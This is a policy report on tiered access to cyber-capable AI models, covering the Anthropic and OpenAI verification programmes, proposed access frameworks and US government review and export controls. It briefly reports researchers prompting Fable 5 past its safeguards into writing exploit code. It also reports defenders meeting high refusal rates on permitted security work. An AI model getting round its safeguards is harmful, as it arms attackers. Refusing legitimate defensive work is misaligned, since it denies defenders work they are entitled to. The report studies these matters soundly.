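On 6 October Anthropic split the programme into three tiers, all of which include Mythos (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The Defense Access tier covers incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. Independent researchers and volunteer software maintainers can apply as individuals. They show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days and sets no default limit on users per organisation.

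Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development, and is open only to organisations. Anthropic asks them for evidence that they already do this work. A testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply both public information about its services and a recent contract, test report or client reference. Applicants must also attest to background checks and organisation-controlled devices.

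A Red Team organisation can have up to 75 users, including administrators. If it exceeds the limit, Anthropic cuts off all the organisation's workspaces until the number comes back down. Anthropic aims to finish reviews within two weeks, but says they are taking longer because of high demand.

Specialized Access, the top tier, is for up to 25 people who test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Applicants have to explain what they can't do with Red Team Access, and the US government takes part in the review. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic directs most infrastructure operators to Defense Access. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Glasswing members, whom the company had invited in April, would move to Specialized Access without needing new approval for the models they already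 had.

Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explains that Fable blocks professional biology and drug development queries because of their dual-use risks. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals a Mythos model with filters loose enough for biology research and development, but keeps the cyber filters on. The Cyber Verification Program loosens the cyber filters and keeps the biology filters on. As a result, two customers with Mythos can get different answers to the same question.

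Anthropic set up the biology programme with the US government and enrolled the first participants itself. The programme was still invite-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). By the time of Fable 5.2, Anthropic was telling life scientists they could apply.

Claude Security lets ordinary business customers use Mythos without prompting it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how, since 21 August, companies on the Claude Enterprise plan have been able to choose one of their code repositories for Mythos to scan. They get a list of flaws, each with a category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix, but they can't ask Mythos to turn a flaw into an attack.

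Anthropic reasons that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards something harmful. This seems right, although a list of a company's unpatched flaws is also sensitive. Someone who had stolen the company's code could use the list, but would still need another way to write the exploits. Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos behind similar interfaces in their products.

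### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI built its first tier around identity checks. Individuals could verify themselves on a website, and companies could ask an OpenAI representative for access for a whole team, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. For the individual check, the company Persona processed a photo of the user's government ID. Approved users got the ordinary models with fewer interruptions on dual-use security work.

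In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and put GPT-5.4-Cyber in its top tier. People who had passed the identity check had to apply again for that model, and OpenAI offered it first to a limited set of security vendors, organisations and researchers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that this extra application didn't feel "particularly different" from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. He was right about the top tier, but the companies differed more clearly in the lower tiers, where OpenAI had a largely automated check for individuals. Anthropic's nearest equivalent was its *Cyber Use Case* form, on which customers could ask for fewer blocks on its weaker models.

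By May the programme had three levels, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares their responses to the same requests. OpenAI first asked for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards either blocked the request or offered something safer, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to run it on. OpenAI then asked for the exploit to be run against a live website. The trusted-access version declined and suggested defensive checks, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tested it on a local service.

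OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and wasn't intended to be much more capable. In August it trained the next version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for skill as well. It also renamed the access tiers and made Trusted Access for Cyber part of Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. Daybreak includes a tier called Daybreak Blue for defensive work and one called Daybreak Red for vulnerability research and authorised attacks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

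OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures for how much the tiers differed. OpenAI compiled requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining exploits and bypassing login systems, and counted how often each version complied.

- GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, with standard safeguards: 1.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue: 2.0%
- GPT-5.5-Cyber: 57.3%
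- GPT-5.6-Cyber: 95.0%

Daybreak Blue removed the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, but this made almost no difference on this test because OpenAI had trained the model itself to refuse. OpenAI had to train a different model to get one that would do the work. The test shows that loosening the filters and retraining the model can produce very different tiers. It gives little evidence of how useful Blue is to defenders, since Blue isn't meant for requests like these.

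The specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, beat the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at turning known vulnerabilities into exploits. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on a test that combined finding flaws with writing reports, and it did best on a harder exploit test when both models had 300 turns to finish. A team that moves up to Red gets a model that refuses fewer requests but is more skilled only on some tasks.

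### The tiers for the GPT-6 series

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold but released it on 3 September with stronger protections. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of Daybreak organisations got access first and that paying customers would follow within days. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This amounts to a tier below the standard one, which users enter by being flagged rather than by applying.

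A customer's access now depends on both their tier and the model they use. OpenAI says its Daybreak Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but leaves the standard safeguards on Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Daybreak Red reduces refusals on those four. Red organisations can also use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but they need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers.

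Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults on a paid plan, verify their identity, and protect the account with a physical security key, a small device they connect when signing in. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business check by Persona followed by OpenAI's own review. Buying more from OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval. Red customers must make staff sign in through their company's central login system, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved network addresses.

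Google also limits the most cyber-capable configuration of its Gemini 3.8 Flash model to a separate access tier, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

### What each tier checks, unlocks and records

| Tier | What the company checks | What the user can do | What the company records | How a user can lose access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Fable | Nothing about the user's profession | General work, including finding flaws in source code | Requests and answers, kept for 30 days by default | A ban for misuse |
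| Anthropic: Defense Access | Photo ID or business registration; secure sign-in | Malware analysis, incident response, validating flaws | Requests and answers, unless the organisation has an exemption | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a policy violation |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Also evidence of offensive testing work and staff background checks | Penetration testing, exploit development | As for Defense Access | As for Defense Access; also suspended above 75 users |
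| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Also a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet | Attack testing of critical infrastructure | As for Defense Access | As for Defense Access; also suspended above 25 users |
| OpenAI: standard | Nothing about the user's profession | Secure code review, patching, threat modelling | Automated monitoring, including of Astra's use of tools | A ban for misuse; flagged users meet stricter refusals |
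| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Photo ID and a security key, or a business check | Malware analysis, incident response, validating patches | Monitoring; zero data retention needs separate approval | Individuals had to meet new account-security rules by 1 October to keep it |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Also a separate review and a central login system | Penetration testing, exploit development, the cyber models | As for Blue | OpenAI retires older models: GPT-5.5-Cyber leaves the API on 1 February 2027 |

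Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its "sole discretion" when it sees a violation. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak has no comparable rule, and some users have lost access without knowing why. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one person describes getting a welcome email for Daybreak Blue, using the service for a day, and then finding their account unverified. OpenAI's support staff passed the case to a specialist. A few forum posts can't show how often this happens or whether OpenAI removed these users on purpose.

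### One request, several answers

Suppose a security engineer at a bank has a supplier's program but not its source code. The engineer has only the compiled version, which consists of machine instructions that people can read only with great effort, and asks a model to work out what the program does and whether an attacker could exploit it. Defenders do this to examine malware and check software they have bought, but attackers also do it to find a way into programs whose source code they can't see.

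If the engineer uses Fable 5.2, the answer will probably come from Opus 4.8, since Anthropic listed searching compiled programs among the tasks that Fable 5.1 hands over. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards and may refuse part of the request. Claude Security is unlikely to help because it scans code repositories, and the supplier has kept the source code.

With Defense Access, the engineer can ask Mythos 5.2 the question. The tier covers malware analysis, so the model should check whether the program hides files or contacts suspicious servers. The engineer can also use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real. If the engineer wants a working exploit to show the supplier, the bank needs Red Team Access, which requires an in-house attack team, or it can hire a testing firm that already has that access. The bank would need Specialized Access only if the program ran something like an interbank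 transfer system and Red Team Access still blocked the test.

At OpenAI, an engineer on the standard tier might get a refusal from GPT-6.2 Astra, or a safer substitute like the one GPT-5.5 offered in the React example. Daybreak Blue covers malware analysis, but only if the engineer switches from GPT-6.2 Astra to GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. With Daybreak Red, the engineer could stay on GPT-6.2 Astra, or use GPT-5.6-Cyber, and go on to write the exploit.

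Both companies also require someone to turn the access on. At the bank, an administrator would have to assign it to the engineer, and in OpenAI's Codex coding tool, an engineer with a ChatGPT login would have to switch it on before sending the request. Approved engineers who forget to do so get the same answer as users without approval. The bank also needs the right to test the program. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to examine, and a supplier might dispute whether that covers reverse-engineering its software.

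OpenAI quickly extended the analysis of compiled programs to a less restricted tier. On 14 April it presented this ability as a new feature of GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most restricted model. By 7 May it listed the same work among the uses of GPT-5.5 available to ordinary trusted-access users.

### Inviting a few or verifying many

OpenAI objected in April to developers choosing which defenders get access, because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could apply automatically to large numbers of people. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI also thought waiting was dangerous, because people were already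 getting stronger hacking abilities from existing models by giving them better tools and more computing time.

Anthropic gave access to 200 organisations, but wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It argued for starting small, with the software that the most people depend on, because a head start is useful only while attackers lack a similar model.

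An invitation list leaves out good defenders the developer has never heard of. An identity check lets in anyone with a valid passport and a believable account of their work, so the developer has to monitor users to catch the dishonest ones. Anthropic's approach was easier to justify for a few months than it would have been permanently, and Anthropic seems to have agreed, since it was planning wider access from the start.

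Neither company has kept to its original design. Anthropic now takes applications from individuals and aims to answer them in two days. OpenAI reviews Daybreak Red customers separately, and its criteria for all Daybreak applicants include the "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". To apply that criterion, OpenAI has to judge whose defence matters most to everyone else, which is close to how Anthropic chose the members of Glasswing.

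Anthropic now offers individual researchers more access than OpenAI does, a reversal of their earlier positions. An independent researcher with a paid Claude plan can apply for Defense Access to use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model, for defensive work, but not for exploit development. If the same researcher passes OpenAI's checks for Daybreak Blue, they still get GPT-6.2 Astra only with its standard safeguards, and individuals can't apply for Red.

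The difference may come from how each company rates its own models. OpenAI gave Astra the highest cyber danger rating in its framework. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its cyber risk categories, even though it said the model had the strongest cyber abilities of any it had released. OpenAI argued for wide access when its best model was rated High, and has been more careful with later models.

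## By what rules should fuller access be given, and who loses by them?

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly worked out their tiers as they went along. Others have proposed general rules for who should get fuller access to a dangerous capability. Differential access, a 2025 framework, ranks the defenders, while the Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model ranks the AI systems. Aspen Digital published a proposal that is mainly about making the decision in public.

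### Differential access

Differential access means arranging access to a model's cyber abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Its developers complained that AI companies tend to ask how somebody might misuse an ability and then restrict it, without checking which defenders could use it safely. The restriction can backfire, since a determined attacker may steal a model, build one, or use an open-weight model only slightly behind the best.

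Under the framework, a developer chooses among three approaches, which get stricter as the model gets more dangerous:

- Promote access: the developer makes the ability widely available and may subsidise defenders or help them to adopt it. This suits modest abilities, such as those that open-weight models already have.
- Manage access: the developer checks who its users are, sorts them into tiers and monitors what they do. This suits abilities of medium to high risk.
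- Deny by default: only a few thoroughly vetted organisations get the model. This is for extreme cases, such as a model that would let a small criminal group do what an intelligence service can do.

Even under deny by default, the developer is supposed to find a way to help defenders. For example, it could run the model itself and tell software makers about the flaws it finds.

To choose an approach, the developer first scores the model on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute. The scale runs from 0 (no cyber skills) to 6 (the skills of a well-resourced state), with apprentice, practitioner and expert levels in between. The model's overall score is its highest score in any area, so a model that performs like an apprentice at one kind of task and like a moderately resourced state at another gets a 5.

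The developer also has to decide what it wants to achieve. If the goal is to catch flaws while people are still writing open-source software, the maintainers need the model. If the goal is to find flaws in software already in use, security researchers may be a better choice.

It then rates possible users on two qualities. Maturity is how well an organisation protects itself and whether it has the staff to use AI tools. Criticality is how much others depend on it. The framework singles out three types of defender.

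| Type of defender | Criticality | Maturity | Examples | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defender | High | High | Apple, Microsoft, large cloud and security companies | First |
| Low-maturity critical actor | High | Low | Many power and water companies | First, with extra help |
| Force multiplier | Low | High | Independent security researchers, universities | Second |

Under the framework, access depends on the model's capability and the type of defender. If a model has modest skills, almost anyone can have it. If it has expert skills, the developer would probably manage access. A keystone defender might get the model with minimal safeguards, while a vetted researcher could use it to write a proof-of-concept exploit but not to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else would get the ordinary version. If the model reaches the level of a state, most of the vetted users lose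 access as well, starting with the force multipliers, because they are numerous and hard to oversee. The framework has no exact cut-offs, so two developers could apply it to the same model and reach different answers.

Power and water companies are a priority, but the framework mostly advises helping the firms that supply and protect them. The utilities themselves often run decades-old equipment and have few staff who understand AI. The framework reviews five attacks or campaigns against infrastructure between 2015 and 2021. Three involved no major software vulnerability, and poor configuration was the main weakness in the other two. The attackers who got into Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, used a remote connection that didn't require a second proof of identity. A model that finds unknown flaws would probably have done little to stop them.

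Project Glasswing closely resembles one of the framework's sample schemes, a "rapid response force" of keystone defenders. OpenAI's early Trusted Access for Cyber was closer to another, in which a developer verifies large numbers of independent researchers. The framework therefore gives some support to both companies' early choices, but it doesn't show which company judged its own model correctly.

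### The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model

Toh and Jain designed their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM) to cover all kinds of AI systems, including cyber. Tier 1, AI for Learning, consists of deliberately limited, open-weight systems that anyone can use anonymously. Tier 2, AI for Exploration, is for research, development and business, and users register and identify themselves as the systems become more capable. Tier 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI, is available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes, and their access is recorded and can be revoked.

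Four axes determine a system's tier:

- Capability, for which tests of dangerous abilities count most and training compute serves only as a floor.
- Autonomy, on a scale from 0 (the system only answers prompts) to 4 (it can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment).
- Domain consequence, which is higher in areas such as biological design, aviation or the control of infrastructure.
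- Usage and safety, meaning what the system is for and how well it has done in safety tests.

Each axis indicates a tier, and the system takes the highest of the four:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_usage/safety)

A coding agent might belong in Tier 2 by its capability, domain and usage but work for long periods with authority to act on outside systems. That autonomy indicates Tier 3, so T = max(2, 3, 2, 2) = 3. An average would be 2.25 and leave the agent in Tier 2. Toh and Jain use the maximum because a harmless purpose shouldn't cancel out a dangerous ability, so a company can't get a frontier model into Tier 1 by calling it a tutor.

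Any system offered for operational use in a high-consequence domain is at least Tier 3. This rule is probably too cautious sometimes. Read literally, it puts a fairly weak program that helps run a water plant in the same tier as Mythos, so the plant would need frontier-level vetting to use it.

Differential access is advice to developers, whereas Toh and Jain want public bodies to assign the tiers. They acknowledge that developers can act quickly, but nobody independent checks the result. Legal thresholds have more authority but are slow and coarse. They recommend that national AI safety institutes certify each system's tier from published evidence, and that an international standards body write the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force writes standards for internet protocols. MAIAM is much less specific about how these bodies would choose among applicants for Tier 3. It lists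 legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse, but doesn't rank them.

### Five questions for a public scheme

Aspen Digital published a proposal by four employees of Comcast, the American telecoms and media company, for what they call Responsible Advanced Access. They model it on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a software flaw reports it privately and the maker gets time to fix it before the details are published. Before this practice became normal, companies often treated such researchers as attackers, and some researchers published flaws without warning.

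The Comcast group argues that AI developers are now handing out early access in a similarly disorderly way. No developer knows what equipment every industry uses, so whole sectors may get nothing. A company that doesn't get access can't tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or relationships. They want a public scheme to answer five questions, and they suggest at least partial answers:

1. Who is eligible? Organisations whose disruption would damage national security, the economy or public safety, and those whose technology puts them in an unusually good position to find important flaws.
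2. What do participants owe in return? They keep the model secure, test in a structured way, and share what they learn with their peers.
3. How does access widen? It widens in phases, so that people can start fixing flaws before more users get the model.
4. Who coordinates? Existing American bodies could, such as the councils through which each infrastructure sector already works with the government.
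5. Who defines the rules? The proposal lists what the rules should contain, including terms of use and penalties for misuse, but doesn't say who should write them.

The authors work for a large telecoms company, which would very likely be eligible under the first answer and so stands to gain. Their point about process still holds. The people running a scheme could answer all five questions and still keep it strict, and rejected applicants would at least know which rule they had failed.

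### A bank, a hospital and a freelance tester

Suppose a developer has a model that can find unknown software flaws and write exploits as well as a human expert. Three applicants want access: a large bank's security team, a rural hospital with two IT staff, and a freelance security tester with a good record who works for small companies.

| Applicant | Differential access | MAIAM | Aspen Digital |
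|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | Near-full access, since it is both critical and mature | Tier 3 access as a vetted organisation | Eligible, and expected to share lessons with other banks |
| Rural hospital | High priority, but likely to fail the security checks; help comes through its suppliers | Has a legitimate need but may fail the vetting | Plausibly eligible, perhaps in a later phase |
| Freelance tester | Partial access, and among the first to lose it | No clear route except through a client | Doesn't fit the eligibility rule well |

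The bank does well under every scheme. It would still be served after Microsoft under differential access, because fixing Windows protects far more people than fixing one bank's systems.

Differential access gives priority to critical organisations such as hospitals, but it also recommends strict baseline checks on security, monitoring and the handling of past incidents, which a hospital with two IT staff could easily fail. The United States has more than 2,000 rural hospitals, many of them chronically short of money and staff, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Rural Hospitals Turn to Threat Intelligence Networks to Strengthen Cybersecurity Defenses*.

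Direct access might not help the hospital much. In *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos* (Becker's), executives at much larger health systems complained that healthcare seemed to be missing from Glasswing's partners. (Anthropic added healthcare organisations in June.) But they also said they depend heavily on other companies' software and on old systems that will never get a patch. A hospital that found a flaw in its patient-records system would have to wait for the vendor to fix it. So it is probably better to give the model to the vendor, as long as the vendor uses it and the hospital can install the updates.

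MAIAM gives auditors and red-teamers structured access in both Tier 2 and Tier 3. This may not cover the freelancer, who tests company networks, because the research that Toh and Jain cite there is about people who test AI systems. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) makes a stronger case for giving such people access. A closed model may prevent misuse, but its value for defence then depends on the developer's private decisions about who gets it, and outsiders can't reproduce the results. The paper recommends verifying and monitoring defenders instead, and cites the thousands of individuals in OpenAI's programme. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI now gives individuals the tier for writing exploits, so the freelancer would need to join or form a firm.

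These schemes are largely compatible. A developer could choose defenders by maturity and criticality, publish the criteria as the Comcast group asks, and let a public body check the ratings. But the hospital would still need money, and the freelancer would still need someone to vouch for them.

### What outsiders lose

Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported that a handful of the largest American banks had early access to Mythos Preview by May. The model was finding hundreds to thousands of weaknesses of low to moderate severity, and it was very good at combining several minor ones into a serious attack. Banks were patching in days what might previously have taken weeks. One of Reuters' sources said smaller banks had neither the budget nor the computing power to use the model, although the large banks were sharing some of what they found.

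A search that read a billion tokens of code and wrote 100 million tokens of analysis would cost $37,500 at Mythos Preview's prices. It would have cost $7,500 with Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's best widely available model. Staff time may be a bigger obstacle. A team at CrowdStrike, a specialist security company, spent a weekend working out how to use Mythos before looking for bugs. A community bank with access but no such team might get very little from it.

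Open-source maintainers have a similar problem. In *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, Ferreira (2026) reported that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two poorly paid maintainers. Without the model, they can't find flaws before attackers do. Even with it, they may receive more reports than they can check if other people have it too. In *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, Zorz (2026) describes a warning that AI coding tools are already adding review work to projects without reliable funding. For many of these projects, paying somebody to review and fix code would probably help more than a free account.

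Independent researchers lose the chance to contribute to security research and to check developers' claims. The cybersecurity community has long valued openness, partly because people working without an employer have made important discoveries. When only a developer and its chosen partners can run a model, other researchers can't test the claims of danger on which the restriction is based. The outside testing of Mythos Preview reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

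### Countries without a frontier developer

Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, said at the end of May that British banks had not yet worked out how to get Mythos, according to GARP, an association of risk managers. He thought a purely national approach couldn't work because the spillovers from this kind of cyber risk are so large. A flaw in software that banks share can spread trouble from a country without access to Mythos to a country that has it.

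In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) call the United States and China producer states and everyone else dependent states. The two producers control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence, and that a foreign government can cut off access to them within days, as the United States did in June. Attackers, they argue, can get similar abilities anyway from open-weight models or ordinary accounts, so a dependent state could lose the best defensive tools while its enemies keep theirs.

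A producer can also restore access selectively and ask for something in return. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the United Arab Emirates, which accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States.

They think building a national frontier model, the obvious response, is unrealistic for almost every country. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts.

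They recommend control over *running* models instead. For tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, a country can build data centres that run open-weight or licensed models for its government and infrastructure. Adapting an open model to a national language costs a few million more. Woodward and Rogoyski also advise dependent states to:

- use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and keep an open-weight model on domestic machines as a fallback;
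- practise switching to the fallback;
- negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria, advance consultation and exceptions for allies;
- share the cost of computing with other countries;
- keep spending on skills and basic security.

They ask producer states to publish their reasons for any restriction. They also want AI companies to apply differential access between countries, so that allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders keep access when other users lose it. Such guarantees may not be enough. The United States kept the ability to deny access to its GPS satellite navigation service in a crisis, and its European allies paid for their own system, Galileo.

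The open-weight fallback is weaker for cyber defence than for most other work. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was the strongest open-weight system tested on exploits when it came out in July. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It never achieved the most severe kind of exploit in 41 attempts at different browser flaws, while the best closed models did so in about 20. Its developer recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, so the weights are of little use without a data centre. The American government was also reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, which could put both the main supplier and the fallback under American control.

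One objection is that the June episode lasted less than three weeks and may not happen again. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, though they admit they are generalising from a single case. They also say that most successful intrusions exploit basic failings, such as unpatched systems, and that a pound spent on basic infrastructure security almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training models. If so, losing frontier access for a few weeks does not yet make a country much less safe. The danger would grow if attackers' models keep improving and defenders have to keep up, so the case for acting now depends a lot on that forecast.

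### Does early access entrench incumbents?

Companies that get a model first can secure their products first and may learn to sell better ones. Some banks without Mythos Preview asked whether JPMorgan had received an advantage, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, that Glasswing might break American antitrust law, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Singh sees two possible violations. The partners share technical information and best practices in a closed group, which could lead them to act alike in the market. They might also be refusing as a group to deal with outsiders. Google could repair its browser while rivals waited, and the group included CrowdStrike but not smaller security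 firms.

Much of the legal case depends on who chose the members. A company acting alone generally has wide freedom to choose its customers, so Anthropic's position is stronger if it chose the members itself. Singh refers to a collective decision to exclude outsiders but gives no evidence that the partners made one. The concern about information sharing doesn't depend on who chose the members.

The economic concern is also stronger for some members than for others. A security firm sells its ability to find flaws, so early access improves its product, and a small rival has to compete without that access. By contrast, when Google fixes its browser early, people who use other browsers are no less safe than before, at least until attackers get a similar model.

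Defenders of early access can point to several ways of reducing the advantage, and they differ a good deal in how much they help.

Anthropic's $100 million in credits lowered the price only for organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview. Claude Security, which a wider group can buy, is more useful to organisations without that access.

**Shared findings.** According to Becker's, Anthropic at first required Glasswing participants to sign non-disclosure agreements but later let them share findings with other organisations. A small bank can benefit if it uses the same software as a large one, but sharing doesn't help much with programs that only the small bank uses.

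The June executive order tells agencies to make cyber tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, including the most capable models "where appropriate". On funding, it only calls for the government's budget office to assess whether existing grant programmes can pay for developing AI that detects vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Linklaters. That assessment may not lead to any funding, and a hospital may need somebody to install patches more than it needs a new detection tool.

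**Short exclusivity.** The differential access framework gives the example of large software makers getting 90 days to search their own systems. A small security firm that Anthropic hadn't invited to Glasswing waited about twice as long for direct access to a Mythos model, from 7 April until the verification programme opened to it on 6 October. Singh proposes that the US Department of Justice review such arrangements in advance, checking how long exclusivity lasts, what information members share and whether they use the model only for security. Companies can already request such a review, and the department completed some quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A favourable letter from the department makes a later lawsuit less likely but doesn't rule it out.

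A fixed end date seems the most useful of these, because it limits the advantage without requiring anyone to judge each applicant. It becomes a problem if the flaws take longer to fix than expected, or if the safeguards for wider release aren't ready by then. A developer could publish the date along with the conditions for extending it.

**Published criteria** let outsiders challenge a decision and prepare a better application, though they don't give anyone access. They could also help an impostor work out what to fake, which is a reason to publish the standard but keep some details of the checks private. Like the companies, the US government has been criticised for not publishing its criteria. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 25 groups from the left and right had asked the White House to publish its framework for pre-release reviews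 of frontier models. Officials had shown the framework to selected technology companies but generally not to smaller and open-source AI developers, who might one day have to follow it.

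## Who decides on access, the company or the government?

In April 2026, Anthropic itself chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview. At the start of June, President Trump signed an order under which developers would voluntarily submit their models for review. But by the end of that month, US officials were approving customers for a new OpenAI model, and Anthropic could offer its strongest model only to organisations on a government list.

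Until then the government had mostly tested models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In May it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The developer still decided whether to release a model and who could have it.

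### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, on the release of new models, gave officials 60 days from 2 June to set up a review process. The text in the Federal Register leaves many of the details for them to decide.

| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | A classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and a threshold for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials | Where the threshold lies |
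| 3(b)(i) | Developers can ask whether a model still in development is covered | What happens if a developer doesn't ask |
| 3(b)(ii) | The government gets a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners" | How long those partners have it before everyone else |
| 3(b)(iii) | The developer and the government select the trusted partners together | The criteria, and who prevails if they disagree |
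| 3(c) | Nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance | Whether officials may use other laws |

The NSA is an intelligence agency that protects military networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it is well placed to judge a model's hacking ability. But it also has its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws, and the government could have such a model for weeks before the makers of the flawed software get it. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" limits on use but doesn't specify them.

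The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though people often describe them as a wait before public release. A developer that follows the whole process therefore waits again before releasing the model publicly, and the order sets no limit on that second wait. The order also gives officials no power to block a release, so a developer could go ahead without breaching it even if government testers found something alarming on the last of the 30 days.

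Clause 3(c) only stops officials from treating Section 3 as authority for a licensing scheme. It doesn't affect their powers under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department could therefore turn to export law ten days later without breaking the order, although the result was hard to reconcile with the order's purpose. Section 5 also rules out using the order to sue the government.

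Section 2(d) created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and the civilian cyber agency, CISA. When many organisations scan the same software with similar models, they find the same flaws and send maintainers duplicate reports. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, check that the flaws are real and decide which patches go out first. This could help a rural hospital that will never qualify for Mythos. Participation is voluntary, and Anthropic has promised to take part. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget, and warned that collecting sensitive details of models and threats in federal systems could attract attackers.

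### The export directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 one week after the order. An administration official told reporters that the government had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person in the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

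The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. The official who spoke to Axios gave another reason, saying the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

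The second reason would apply to any model with strong hacking skills, even if no one had bypassed its filters. Project Glasswing is based on the same reasoning, but here the government is the defender that needs a head start. Anthropic had accepted that reasoning for software companies in April, but it had not planned to act on it by withdrawing a product from the public.

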